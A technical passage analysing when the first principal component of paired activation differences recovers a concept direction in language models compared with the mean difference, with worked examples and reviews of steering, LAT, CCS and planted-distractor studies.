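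r / (r + g) × (1 − g/r²) if r > √g, and 0 otherwise.

The first factor is the accuracy of the mean, and the second accounts for the accuracy lost by ignoring orientation. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, obtain the same expression for data with a fixed shift and no centring, so the expression also applies to uncentred PC1 without any flips. Scaling each difference to unit length, as LAT does, would change little under this model, because isotropic noise in thousands of dimensions gives all the differences almost the same length.

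LAT typically uses at most 128 pairs, and the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 has a width of 4,096 coordinates. With these values, g = 32, and PC1 needs r to exceed 5.7. If r = 8, the mean is about 63 degrees from the true direction (squared cosine 0.20), and PC1 is about 72 degrees from it (squared cosine 0.10).

Directions this far off can still be useful for detection, because most of the error lies in directions along which new texts vary little. The mean would order about 90% of new pairs of the same kind correctly, and PC1 about 81%. At that accuracy, choosing PC1's sign from five labelled pairs would give the wrong sign about 5% of the time.

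PC1 from 128 pairs is about as accurate as the mean difference from 57 pairs. With 64 pairs, PC1 is at its threshold and has a squared cosine of 0, while the mean difference has a squared cosine of 0.11.

The threshold exists because PCA selects the direction with the most variance, and when there are few vectors compared with their coordinates, noise alone will give some direction unusually high variance by chance. In this example, the largest variance from noise alone would be 44.3σ² (1.08% of the total), and the variance along PC1 with the concept present is 45σ² (1.10%). A researcher could hardly tell from the variance alone whether PC1 reflects the concept.

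This threshold is called the BBP transition, after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché. Nadler credits Paul with an independent derivation close to his own. *The eigenvalues and eigenvectors of finite, low rank perturbations* (Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi, 2009) describes the change geometrically. Above the threshold, the leading eigenvector lies on a cone around the true direction, and below it, is equally likely to point in any direction.

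The threshold is sharp only in the limit of infinitely large data. With finite data, Nadler finds no fixed critical value, but PC1 can still suddenly lose its relation to the true direction when the variance of the strongest noise direction exceeds that of the signal. He calls this "loss of tracking". Because 45 is so close to 44.3, different samples of 128 pairs could give PC1s of quite different quality, and 0.10 is only a guide to the quality of any one of them.

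Stronger contrasts help PC1 more than they help the mean, and with very strong contrasts ignoring the labels no longer reduces accuracy. If r rises from 8 to 20, the mean's squared cosine goes from 0.20 to 0.38 and PC1's from 0.10 to 0.35. This may partly explain why Zou and colleagues' power directions generalised better when they paired scenarios that differed more in power.

### PC1 has to guess the orientations

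Intuitively, the factor 1 − g/r² arises because the mean gives every pair the right sign when the labels are correct, whereas PC1 weights each pair by its projection, so the signs depend on the same noisy vectors that PC1 summarises. Some pairs therefore get too much weight, some too little and some the wrong sign.

Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi also derive how accurate these weights are. List the weights of the n pairs as one vector and the true orientations, +1 or −1, as another, and let ρ be the cosine of the angle between the two, once PC1 has the right overall sign. Above the threshold, their result becomes

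ρ² = (r² − g) / (r² + r).

Substituting this into the formula for PC1 and simplifying gives a squared cosine with v of

rρ² / (rρ² + g)

which is the formula for the mean with r reduced to rρ². In the example with r = 8, ρ is two-thirds. The same formula describes a mean computed with imperfect labels, and there ρ is the cosine between the labels and the truth. If a share q of the labels is wrong, that cosine is 1 − 2q, which equals two-thirds when q is one-sixth. PC1 without any labels is thus as accurate here as a mean in which one pair in six is the wrong way round.

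### When some pairs are the wrong way round

If a fraction q of the pairs is reversed, each reversed pair cancels a correct one, so the concept's contribution to the mean difference shrinks by the factor 1 − 2q while the noise stays the same. On average, the mean still points towards the concept as long as fewer than half the pairs are reversed. A larger multiplier can restore its length for steering, but also enlarges the noise. Reversing pairs does not change PC1, provided the analysis is uncentred or the signs are balanced.

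The two estimates are equally accurate when the labels are as good as PC1's own guesses, that is, when

(1 − 2q)² = (r² − g) / (r² + r).

The following values are for 128 pairs and 4,096 coordinates.

| r | Mean, correct labels | Mean, 10% reversed | PC1 | Share reversed at which PC1 draws level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0 | 50% |
| 8 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 17% |
| 20 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 3% |
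| 100 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.3% |

At r = 20, PC1 becomes a better estimate than the mean once about 3% of the pairs are reversed, or four pairs out of 128. At r = 100 a single reversed pair is enough, although the difference it makes is trivial. With weak contrasts it takes many more errors, and at r = 8 the mean is still the better estimate with 10% of its labels wrong. Strong contrasts favour PC1 because they make each pair's orientation easy to infer from the data, so the mean gains too little from correct labels to offset the harm from wrong ones.

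Wrong labels can still give PC1 the wrong sign. If PC1 orders 90% of pairs correctly and 10% of the labels are wrong, PC1 and the labels agree on only 82% of pairs, and the chance that a majority vote over five pairs gives the wrong sign rises from 0.9% to about 4%. Using more pairs in the vote easily reduces this risk.

How often pairs are reversed depends on where the labels come from. When a prompt tells the model to be honest or dishonest, the label is correct by construction, apart from programming mistakes. Human judgements about which of two scenarios is more pleasant are more likely to be wrong.

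A factually correct label can also misstate what the model believes. Zou and colleagues distinguish dishonesty from capability failures, in which a model sincerely holds a false belief. If a model believes a popular misconception, the activation difference from the misconception to the truth may point backwards along the direction that represents what the model believes. That difference would partly cancel the correctly oriented ones in the mean, but it would still help PC1 find the line they share. PC1 is therefore attractive for finding what a model believes rather than what is true, but only if belief is what varies most within the pairs.

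A reversed pair is an extreme case of uneven concept strength, because its strength is negative. More generally, the accuracy of the mean depends on the square of the average strength, E[a]², while that of PC1 depends on the average of the squared strength, E[a²], which is larger when the strength varies. Nadler's formula covers this case because the random number in his model does not have to be +1 or −1. If r is 8 when calculated from the average strength, PC1 becomes more accurate than the mean once the standard deviation of the strength exceeds about 66% of its average, even if every label is right. At 30%, PC1 reaches a squared cosine of only 0.12, against 0.20 for the mean. The strength would therefore have to vary a great deal between pairs before the extra weight PC1 gives to strong pairs made up for ignoring the labels.

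### Noise in real activations

The noise in a language model's activations is unlikely to be isotropic, because topic, length and wording may each shift the differences along a few particular directions. This affects PC1 much more than the mean. The squared length of the noise remaining in the mean is the total variance divided by n, however that variance is spread over the directions.

Even a modest concentration of the noise can remove all of PC1's accuracy without affecting the mean's. Suppose that, starting from r = 8 and 128 pairs, we confine the noise to half of the 4,096 coordinates, doubling the variance in each to keep the total unchanged, and that the concept direction lies within that half. There are now 16 coordinates per pair, and the doubled variance halves r to 4. The mean's squared cosine is still 4/(4 + 16) = 0.20, but PC1's falls from 0.10 to 0 because r no longer exceeds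 the threshold of √16 = 4.

Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi's theorems allow many other distributions of noise variance, and the threshold depends on the distribution. The theorems also require that the concept direction be unrelated to the directions in which the noise is strong, and that no noise direction have a variance clearly separate from the rest. A consistent difference in length across all the pairs could easily break the second condition, and a concept that the model represents partly in the same direction as length would break the first.

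Some evidence from real activations suggests that variance is spread very unevenly across components. When Zou and colleagues applied PCA to unlabelled activations from more and less pleasant scenarios, the first component explained far more variance than any of the next nine. If the noise were isotropic, with 128 vectors and 4,096 coordinates, r would have to be about 1,000 for the first component to explain even 20% of the variance. Either the concept's shift was enormous compared with the noise in a single coordinate, in which case PC1 and the mean would be almost equally precise, or much of the variance along that component came from structured variation other than the concept. Zou and colleagues favour the first explanation, and their component did separate the two kinds of scenario, but it could have done so while still containing a good deal of nuisance variation.

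The number of pairs can also overstate the amount of independent data. When LAT takes a difference from every token of a response, twenty of these differences may hold only as much information as a few independent pairs, so the true ratio of coordinates to pairs is higher than it appears. This makes both estimates less accurate, especially PC1, which may fall below its threshold.

A researcher can measure the precision of the mean without assuming isotropic noise by computing the mean separately on two halves of the data and taking the cosine between the results. Both results contain the same shift, and their noise is nearly uncorrelated, so this cosine is roughly the squared cosine of either result with the true average difference. In bamdad's test of repeng, the cosine between the halves was about 0.98. Under the isotropic formula, that value would imply an r large enough for uncentred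 PC1 to lose less than 0.1% of the mean's accuracy. Those pairs all shared one positive prompt, which may have made their average difference unusually large. But wherever two halves agree so closely, random noise cannot explain a large gap between PC1 and the mean, and the likelier causes are centring or a strong nuisance direction.

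## When other variation outweighs the concept

PC1 can align with a strong nuisance direction instead of the concept, even when every label is correct and there are plenty of pairs. Text length could plausibly cause this. If the positive text is longer in some pairs and shorter in others, the differences vary along the direction that represents length, and that variation may exceed the shift due to the concept. The calculations below use the second-moment matrix, so they apply to uncentred PCA and to balanced flips, the two cases in which PC1 is most likely to recover the concept.

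### An abrupt switch

Let every pair move the activation by the same distance m along the concept direction v. (In earlier formulas m was the mean difference itself, but here it is only a length.) Let all the nuisance lie along one direction w, also of length 1, with an average of zero and a variance of t². The second-moment matrix is then

m² vvᵀ + t² wwᵀ.

If the concept direction v and the nuisance direction w are at right angles, both are eigenvectors, with eigenvalues m² and t². PC1 is therefore whichever direction has the larger eigenvalue, not a mixture of the two. With m = 2, PC1 lies exactly on the concept direction when the nuisance has a standard deviation of 1.99, but is 90 degrees away when the standard deviation is 2.01.

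When the concept shift is m = 2 and the nuisance standard deviation is t = 3, PC1 is the nuisance direction, at 90 degrees to the concept. Averaging 100 pairs reduces the nuisance standard deviation to 3/√100 = 0.3 while the shift stays at 2, so the mean difference is typically about 8.5 degrees from the concept direction.

*VISPA* (2026), a method for steering models towards particular values, uses PC1 of the pair differences as a lightweight baseline and describes it as the dominant axis along which positive and negative examples differ. This is accurate, but that axis represents the value only if the value shifts the activations more than any other source of difference within the pairs does.

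If the concept's strength varies across pairs, PC1 is slightly more likely to match the concept direction, because the concept's eigenvalue becomes m² plus the variance of the strength. In the example, though, the standard deviation of the strength would have to exceed 2.2, which is more than the average strength, for PC1 to switch back to the concept.

LAT scales each difference to unit length, which can also change the point at which PC1 switches from the concept to the nuisance, depending on how the nuisance is distributed. If the nuisance is always +3 or −3, every difference has the same length and scaling changes nothing. If it follows a normal distribution, the pairs with the most nuisance have the longest differences, so scaling reduces their weight, and PC1 remains the concept until t² reaches about 2.7 m². LAT would then find the concept with m = 2 and t = 3. Scaling no longer helps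 when most of each difference's length comes from many other weak nuisances, because all the differences then have similar lengths whatever their position along w.

### Nuisance that overlaps with the concept

A model may represent length and the concept in directions that partly overlap. Let θ be the angle between w and v. A unit vector at an angle φ from v, turned towards w, has a mean square of

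m² cos²φ + t² cos²(θ − φ)

and setting the derivative to zero gives the position of PC1:

tan 2φ = t² sin 2θ / (m² + t² cos 2θ).

The angle 2φ lies between 0 and 180 degrees, so it is more than 90 degrees when the denominator is negative. With m = 2, t = 3 and θ = 60 degrees, the right-hand side is 7.79 divided by −0.5, so 2φ is about 94 degrees and PC1 is about 47 degrees from the concept. The same formula gives the other angles below, all for m = 2.

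| Nuisance standard deviation t | θ = 90° | θ = 80° | θ = 60° | θ = 30° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 3° | 7° | 5° |
| 1.5 | 0° | 11° | 17° | 10° |
| 2 | undefined | 40° | 30° | 15° |
| 3 | 90° | 73° | 47° | 21° |
| 4 | 90° | 77° | 53° | 25° |

When the concept and nuisance directions overlap, PC1 rotates gradually from the concept toward the nuisance as the nuisance gets stronger, instead of switching abruptly. When t equals m, PC1 lies exactly halfway between them. A weak nuisance now pulls PC1 somewhat off the concept, but a strong one does less harm than it would without overlap, because PC1 is never further from the concept than the nuisance direction is.

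Partial errors may be harder to notice. A PC1 at 47 degrees to the concept direction has a component of 0.68 along it, so adding PC1 to the activations would probably still have some of the intended effect. The perpendicular component of 0.73 could also change the output in ways that a test for the concept alone would miss.

### Why more pairs help only the mean

The nuisance's positive and negative values cancel when the differences are averaged. PCA uses their squares, which cannot cancel, so the nuisance still contributes t² to the second-moment matrix however many pairs there are. In the right-angled example, PC1 even moves away from the concept direction as the number of pairs grows.

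| Pairs | Typical error of the mean | Typical error of uncentred PC1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25° | 71° |
| 100 | 8.5° | 83° |
| 1,000 | 2.7° | 88° |
| Unlimited | 0° | 90° |

In a small sample, the nuisance variation does not average exactly to zero. The resulting chance correlation with the concept's shift tilts PC1 slightly towards the concept direction. With more data, the correlation disappears and PC1 aligns with the nuisance direction.

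Concentrating the noise in half the coordinates already made PC1 less accurate, and a single nuisance direction is the extreme case. Suppose the nuisance has a variance of 1 in each of 100 directions at right angles to the concept, for a total of 100. With m = 2 and 100 pairs, the formulas for isotropic noise give an error of about 27 degrees for the mean and about 30 degrees for PC1. If the total variance is only 9 but all of it lies in one direction, the mean's error falls to 8.5 degrees while PC1's rises to 83. A researcher who wants to use PC1 should therefore first check the pairs for single systematic differences besides the concept.

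### Subtracting the nuisance

Labels make it possible to remove the spread that misleads PCA. Write d̄ for the mean difference and C for the covariance matrix of the unflipped differences. For any sample,

(1/n) Σ dᵢdᵢᵀ − C = d̄ d̄ᵀ.

Every column of the matrix on the right is a multiple of d̄, so its only eigenvector with a non-zero eigenvalue points along the mean difference. The second-moment matrix is the sum of this squared shift and the spread around it, so subtracting the spread leaves the mean's direction. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) keeps the two parts separate. It matches clusters of source and target activations and writes each cluster-to-cluster steering vector as an overall mean plus a combination of principal components of the centred covariance. The mean is what the steering vectors share, and the components describe how they should vary across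 activation space.

The subtraction is a special case of contrastive PCA, which Abid, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Contrastive Principal Component Analysis*, introduced for data in which uninteresting variation dominates. Their method takes a target dataset and a background dataset, with covariance matrices C_X and C_Y, and finds the leading eigenvectors of

C_X − α C_Y.

The parameter α sets how heavily the method penalises background variance. At α = 0, the method is ordinary PCA on the target. As α approaches infinity, the method is restricted to directions in which the background does not vary.

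In one demonstration, Abid and colleagues placed handwritten zeros and ones on photographs of grass. The first two ordinary principal components of the 5,000 images mostly captured variation in the grass and barely separated the digits. With other grass photographs as the background and α = 2, the images formed two clusters, one for each digit. Photographs of bicycles or sky worked about as well as grass, so the background's covariance only needs to roughly match that of the unwanted variation.

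This method gives the mean difference when the target contains every difference once with each sign, the background is the unflipped differences, and α = 1. The target's covariance is then the second-moment matrix, and the subtraction leaves d̄d̄ᵀ. This is a roundabout way to compute an average, and it needs the same orientation labels, but it is useful for seeing what happens at other values of α. In the example with θ = 60 degrees, the leading direction is 47 degrees from the concept at α = 0, 33 degrees at α = 0.5 and 0 degrees at α = 1. Above 1, it turns past the concept, away from the nuisance, and approaches a right angle with w. A direction at right angles to the nuisance can be better for detection than the concept direction itself, because changes in the nuisance no longer affect the score.

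A researcher without orientation labels could build the background from pairs that differ in length, topic or wording but not in the concept. An approximate match in nuisance variance would often be enough. If that variance were 6 in the background instead of 9, subtracting it with α = 1 would leave 3, which is below the concept's 4. PC1 would then align with the concept again if the two directions were at right angles, and if they were 60 degrees apart, its error would fall from 47 to 23 degrees. If the background pairs also differed in the concept, the subtraction would remove some of the concept's variance too.

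The mean is also vulnerable to nuisance variation that does not average to zero. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, tested this by drawing about 90% of the training examples for ten concepts from a single topic cluster. They measured each steering direction relative to the average of all the concept classes. The resulting direction had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction, and its steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306 on a scale from 0 to 2. PCA on the same second-moment matrix would not have avoided the problem, because a constant topic shift adds to the concept's shift there too.

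Their remedy resembles contrastive PCA. They subtract the average scatter of the other concepts from the scatter of the target concept, keep the leading eigenvectors, and project the mean-based direction onto them. Without using topic labels, this lowered the cosine with the topic to 0.071 and gave a score of 0.543. Matched contrast pairs would prevent this bias more directly.

Xenos and colleagues also compared the mean difference with a version of PC1. They subtracted the average negative activation from each positive one, took the leading direction without centring, and gave it the same sign as the mean difference. This variant keeps the full shift, but it does not pair examples to remove topic and other shared context, so all the variation among the positive examples counts as nuisance in the switch condition. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and measure how strongly the steered output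 expresses the trait, provided the output is fluent and follows the prompt.

| Model and target | No steering | PC1 | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, personality | 66.9 | 68.8 | 75.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, personality | 67.7 | 71.8 | 77.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B, personality | 60.7 | 75.8 | 77.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, emotion | 16.5 | 56.4 | 58.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, emotion | 19.7 | 60.7 | 61.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B, emotion | 23.2 | 78.4 | 78.9 |

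For emotions, PC1 and the mean difference performed almost equally, as expected when the concept's shift is larger than any other variation. For personality in Llama, PC1 achieved less than a quarter of the mean difference's improvement, possibly because it pointed mostly along some other source of variation. Without the angles between the vectors, this is a guess, but neither PC1's sign nor centring can explain the gap.

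### How well real differences agree

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured how closely the difference vectors for one behaviour agree. The study used the 2023 model Llama 2-7B-Chat and 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour, such as whether it prefers a small reward now to a larger one later. Each pair contained the same question twice, once with the answer that matches the behaviour and once with the answer that does not. Braun took activations from layer 13 at the answer token and averaged 250 differences to make each steering vector.

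Agreement between the individual differences and their mean varied widely between behaviours. In the six datasets where steering worked best, the differences had high cosines with the mean. In the six where it worked worst, they were much more dispersed, and some were at right angles to the mean. Across the 36 datasets, higher agreement went with larger steering effects and with fewer questions on which steering pushed the model the wrong way. This happened on about a third of all questions, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets.

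The lengths of the vectors allow a rough test of the switch condition. In the most steerable datasets, individual differences were about twice as long as their mean, and in the least steerable they were more than four times as long. Braun found that lengths varied little within a dataset, so squaring these ratios gives a good estimate of the average squared length relative to that of the mean. The total variance around the mean is therefore about three times the squared shift when differences are twice as long as their mean, and about fifteen times when they are four times as long.

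A nuisance direction at right angles to the concept must account for a third of the spread to become PC1 in the first case, but only a fifteenth in the second. Braun computed no principal components, so we don't know whether any direction reached those shares. But a fifteenth is easy to reach in data with systematic differences, and scaling the differences to unit length would hardly raise that threshold when their lengths are already similar.

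The answer tokens are a likely source of such a direction. The matching answer can be "A" in one question and "B" in another, or "Yes" in one and "No" in another, so subtracting the two versions adds the difference between the answer tokens, with a sign that varies across questions. If the answers are balanced, this contribution cancels in the mean but has its full effect on PC1. Scaling gives no protection against it because it takes two opposite values.

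Braun also tested prompts that told the model to show or avoid the behaviour. When no answer was appended, these produced much closer agreement. For most datasets, the mean of ten pairs had a cosine above 0.95 with the mean of 500. In the simple model, this implies a total spread of at most about 1.1 times the squared shift. Uncentred PC1 could then differ much from the mean only if nearly all the spread lay in one direction. Zou and colleagues' honesty prompts also use paired instructions, and in both cases some of the agreement may come from the fixed difference in wording between the two instructions. In Braun's experiments, no type of prompt clearly steered better than the others.

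With the original prompts, the mean needed more pairs. For most datasets, its cosine with the 500-pair mean exceeded 0.9 at 100 pairs and 0.95 at 150. These figures somewhat overstate the mean's stability, because the smaller samples came from the same 500 pairs. For differences four times as long as their mean, the simple model predicts a cosine of 0.95 between the mean of 100 pairs and the mean of all 500, but only 0.87 between the means of two separate samples of 100. An earlier paper on the same datasets, *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* by Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), reports that vectors from 5 to 30 pairs varied too much to show real differences between prompt types. LAT often uses a number of pairs in this range.

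Both studies cover one model and multiple-choice questions only. Pairs of longer texts may agree more or less closely than these.

### Checks on a new set of pairs

Researchers often report the share of variance that PC1 explains, but a large share shows only that one direction dominates. In the right-angled example, PC1 is entirely nuisance and explains 9/13, or 69%, of the total mean square. If the concept's shift were 3 and the nuisance's standard deviation were 2, the eigenvalues would still be 9 and 4 and PC1 would explain the same share, but it would be the concept direction. Raising the nuisance's standard deviation t to 6 in the original example increases the share to 90%.

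Zou and colleagues found a dominant first component for utility, but scenarios that differed mainly in length or subject could produce the same spectrum. Showing that a component tracks utility requires testing it against labels, which they also did, or measuring its effects on the model's output.

The cosine between PC1 and the mean difference is more informative. A researcher can compute it in one line of code and should do so at each layer, ignoring the sign. If it is close to 1, the two methods give nearly the same direction. Two unrelated directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, so a value of 0.2 is far above chance, but the directions are still 78 degrees apart.

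When the cosine is low, it helps to split the mean square along each direction. For a unit vector u,

(1/n) Σ (dᵢ·u)² = (d̄·u)² + uᵀCu

where the first term on the right is the squared shift and the second is the spread. The table applies this to the worked example, with pairwise accuracy calculated for normally distributed nuisance.

| Direction | Squared shift | Spread | Share of total | Pairs in the right order |
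|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC1, θ = 90° | 0 | 9 | 69% | 50% |
| Mean, θ = 90° | 4 | 0 | 31% | 100% |
| PC1, θ = 60° | 1.9 | 8.5 | 80% | 68% |
| Mean, θ = 60° | 4 | 2.25 | 48% | 91% |

PC1 has the larger share in both cases and orders fewer pairs correctly. When the projections on PC1 have a large spread but almost no shift, PC1 reflects something that varies within the pairs but has little to do with their labels. Reading the pairs with the most extreme projections, or correlating the projections with the difference in length, may reveal what it is. In real data, accuracy should be measured on held-out pairs, because the mean fits its own training pairs too well.

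It also helps to measure how stable PC1 and the mean are. The split-half comparison that bamdad ran on repeng works for both, and researchers should repeat it over several random splits. If several difference vectors come from tokens of the same statement, they should all go into the same half. The results are easiest to interpret together with the cosine between PC1 and the mean.

| PC1 across halves | Mean across halves | PC1 against mean | Likely explanation |
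|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | Close | The concept or a shared artefact dominates |
| Stable | Stable | Far apart | Strong nuisance direction, or centring without flips |
| Unstable | Stable | Far apart | No direction clearly leads the others |
| Unstable | Unstable | Either | Too few pairs, or little shift in common |

Repeating the PCA without centring separates the two explanations in the second row. If PC1 then moves to the mean, centring caused the gap.

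A direction that is stable under resampling can still be wrong, because resampling keeps every artefact that the pairs share. Changing the prompts is a harder test. Braun built steering vectors for the same behaviours from seven types of prompt, using 250 pairs for each vector, and found cosines between 0.07 and 0.86 for vectors from different types. Part of this variation came from reading some activations before the answer and others after it.

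A more direct test of PC1 uses control pairs, whose members differ in wording, length or answer letter but express the concept equally. If their uncentred PC1 closely matches that of the real pairs, the real pairs' PC1 probably reflects nuisance variation, and the control pairs can then serve as the background dataset for contrastive PCA.

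## Experiments on pairs with unknown orientation and planted distractions

Most of these checks compare PC1 with the mean difference, so they need orientation labels. The case for PC1 is strongest when nobody has those labels. For example, a researcher may want to know what a model represents as true on questions that people cannot answer reliably, where nobody can say which member of a pair is true.

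### Truth values as coin flips

Take a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and run the model on it twice, once with "Yes" added at the end and once with "No". One of the two texts is true, but the researcher doesn't need to know which. Subtracting the "No" activation from the "Yes" activation gives

d = b + s a v + e

where b is the effect of the answer word, v is the truth direction and a is the distance between true and false along it. The sign s is +1 if the correct answer is yes and −1 if it is no.

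If the two answers are equally common, the signs cancel and the mean difference tends to b, the direction from "No" to "Yes", which contains nothing about truth. Subtracting this mean from every difference removes the answer word and leaves s a v + e, where the unknown truth values act as random sign flips. PC1 is therefore the truth direction, provided that truth causes more variation than any other source.

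Suppose truth moves the activations by 2 along the first axis and the answer word moves them by 5 along the second. The differences are (2, 5) when the answer is yes and (−2, 5) when it is no. Their mean is (0, 5), so centring leaves (2, 0) and (−2, 0), and PC1 is (1, 0). Without centring, the mean squares are 4 for truth and 25 for the answer word, so PC1 would be the answer-word direction. Random flips would have much the same effect, because they stop centring from removing the answer-word component. Yes/no pairs therefore need PCA with centring and no flips, which is the version that fails on labelled pairs.

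As with random flips, the signs need to be reasonably balanced. If a fraction p of the correct answers is yes, centring keeps 4p(1 − p) of the average shift's contribution, or only about 4% when 99% of the answers are yes.

### Accuracy without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tested this idea in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They centred the differences by subtracting the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation and the average "No" activation from every "No" activation. They also rescaled the activations, but considered this less essential. They then projected the differences on PC1 and split them at zero. They compare the method to the word-embedding work of Bolukbasi and colleagues, but say that theirs needs no labels. The word-embedding algorithm also keeps the average difference, so on yes/no pairs it would return the answer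 word.

Their main method was contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a small classifier to turn an activation into a probability p that the text is true. Writing x⁺ and x⁻ for the "Yes" and "No" texts, it minimises the average of

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

over the questions. The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second rules out the trivial solution of giving both texts a probability of one half.

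Burns and colleagues tested six language models released between 2019 and 2021 on ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics, story endings and yes/no questions about a passage. If a dataset had other labels, such as "positive" and "negative", they used those instead of "Yes" and "No". They balanced the labels in every dataset, which is the best case for PC1. They sampled 1,000 examples from each dataset (500 from the smallest), used 60% to find the direction and 40% to test it, and averaged the results over about nine prompts per dataset. The last column below shows results for logistic regression trained on the correct answers, which they treat as a ceiling.

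| Model | PC1 | CCS | Regression with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 65.7% | 62.1% | 79.8% |
| DeBERTa | 77.0% | 78.5% | 86.1% |
| GPT-J | 60.8% | 61.7% | 78.1% |
| T5 | 68.3% | 71.5% | 84.6% |
| UnifiedQA | 78.8% | 82.1% | 89.8% |
| Average of these five | 70.1% | 71.2% | 83.7% |
| T0 | 65.3% | 77.6% | 90.5% |

PC1's accuracy was within about a percentage point of CCS's, although PC1 does not use the rule that probabilities should add up to one. It also did better than the models' own answers, which averaged 67.2% after a correction for favouring one answer. Burns and colleagues chose the sign that scored better on the test set, which would raise the expected score of random guessing on 400 questions from 50% to about 52%. They also describe a way to find the sign without labels. If two statements fall on opposite sides, one of them is false, so joining them with "and" gives a false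 statement, and the side where that statement falls is the false side.

Burns and colleagues left T0 out of the average because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. On T0, PC1 scored 25 points below the regression. They worried that PCA depends on the scale of each direction, which a network could change in one layer and undo in the next without behaving any differently. They therefore tried another method, which looks for a direction along which the differences form two tight clusters. It scored 79.0% on T0 and averaged 70.2% on the other five models. So true and false answers in T0 were probably well separated along a direction that did not have the most variance.

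The results do not include a comparison between PC1 and a mean difference that uses truth labels. This mean is easy to compute by centring the differences, reversing those for which the answer is no, and averaging. The 13.6-point gap between PC1 and the regression reflects both the regression's use of labels and its more flexible way of fitting them.

Zou and colleagues later compared LAT with CCS on six of the same datasets, using DeBERTa.

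| Dataset | CCS | LAT |
|---|---|---|
| COPA (causes and effects) | 61% | 90% |
| RTE (whether one text implies another) | 82% | 90% |
| BoolQ (questions about a passage) | 67% | 77% |
| QNLI (whether a sentence answers a question) | 68% | 70% |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 52% | 70% |
| Story Cloze (story endings) | 86% | 97% |
| Average | 69% | 82% |

The two columns come from different experiments, so they don't directly compare PCA with CCS. Zou and colleagues took the CCS figures from Burns and colleagues, who read the activation at the last token of prompts ending in a proposed answer. For LAT, Zou and colleagues wrote their own template for each task and read the activation at the word that names the concept, such as "plausible" or "entailment". When Burns and colleagues applied PC1 and CCS to the same DeBERTa activations, PC1 was 1.5 points worse on average over the ten datasets.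 The switch from CCS to PCA is therefore unlikely to explain a gain of 13 points, most of which probably comes from the templates and token positions.

### Planted words and opinions

Burns and colleagues motivated CCS by arguing that few features other than truth would satisfy its consistency condition. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy it. Let h be 1 for questions with the property and 0 for the rest. A classifier that gives p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h makes both terms of the CCS loss zero. The proof shows only that such a classifier could exist, and a linear classifier might not be able to express it. The condition should also hold for binary variables in general, according to *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025), a reanalysis of CCS.

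Farquhar and colleagues planted properties unrelated to the right answer in three of the earlier datasets to see what the methods would find. They tested Chinchilla (70 billion parameters), T5 (11 billion parameters) and a version of T5 trained to follow instructions. For PCA, they used the method from Burns and colleagues, with centring and no flips.

In the first experiment, Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" to the end of half the prompts, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the rest. Both members of a pair received the same word, so subtraction removes whatever the word adds equally to both activations. But the planted word comes after the answer, and the answer's effect on the final activation can depend on which word comes last. The answer effect b then differs between the two groups, say b̄ + c w for "Banana" and b̄ − c w for "Shed". Centring removes b̄ and leaves a term of ±c w, with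 signs as evenly balanced as those of the truth term. PC1 then follows the term with the larger coefficient, a or c. Farquhar and colleagues did not measure these terms, but their results fit this account.

On film reviews with Chinchilla, PCA normally classified sentiment well. With the planted words, its accuracy on sentiment was 50%, which is chance, but it distinguished "Banana" from "Shed" with high accuracy. On DBpedia, a topic classification dataset, the same words reduced PCA's accuracy only slightly. There, the first component tracked the correct answer and the second tracked the planted word.

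The second experiment used a more natural distraction. Each prompt introduced Alice as an expert and reported her opinion of the review, randomly chosen to be positive or negative. PCA's direction predicted Alice's opinion but predicted the review's sentiment poorly. Stating the opinion once was enough for Chinchilla and the original T5, but Farquhar and colleagues had to state it five times to get a clear effect in the instruction-trained T5.

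In the third experiment, Alice gave no opinion on the test texts, half of which were about companies. Worked examples showed her avoiding the answer "Company" because she disliked capitalism. The table describes the Chinchilla results in words because Farquhar and colleagues present most accuracies as plots.

| Change to the prompts | Data | PC1 | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Banana" or "Shed" | Film reviews | Found the word, 50% on sentiment | Found the word in many runs |
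| "Banana" or "Shed" | Topics | Mostly kept the topic | Found the topic in some runs and the word in others |
| Alice's stated opinion | Film reviews | Found the opinion | Found the opinion |
| Alice's implied opinion | Topics | Kept the topic | Found the opinion in almost half the runs |

CCS can converge on either of two features depending on its random starting point, which was the only difference between its runs. PCA has a single best solution and usually returns the same one, so it is more reliable than CCS when truth has the most variance and consistently wrong when another feature does. CCS and PCA also classified examples the same way more often than independent methods with the same accuracies would. Farquhar and colleagues cite an estimate by Scott Emmons that PCA is 97–98% as effective as CCS, and conclude that the contrast pairs account for most of CCS's performance.

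Farquhar and colleagues point out that the direction the methods found for Alice's opinion might represent only whether the answer at the end repeats the word in that opinion. Either feature is a distraction from sentiment, so this uncertainty doesn't affect how we judge PC1.

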